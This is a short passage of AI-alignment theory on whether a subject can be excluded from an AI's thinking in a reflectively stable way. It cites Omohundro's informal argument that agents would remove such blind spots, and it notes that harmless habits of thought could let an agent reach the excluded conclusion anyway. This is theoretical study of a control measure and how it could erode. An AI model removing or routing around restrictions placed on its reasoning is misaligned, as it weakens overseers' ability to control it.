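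In 2015 Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had investigated how to exclude a subject from an AI's thinking in a reflectively stable way, and the theorems of 2025 don't provide a method. Omohundro's argument that agents would remove such blind spots is informal, so it doesn't settle the question. An agent that wanted to keep its blind spot might also lose it by accident, if individually harmless habits of thought together let it derive the conclusion.
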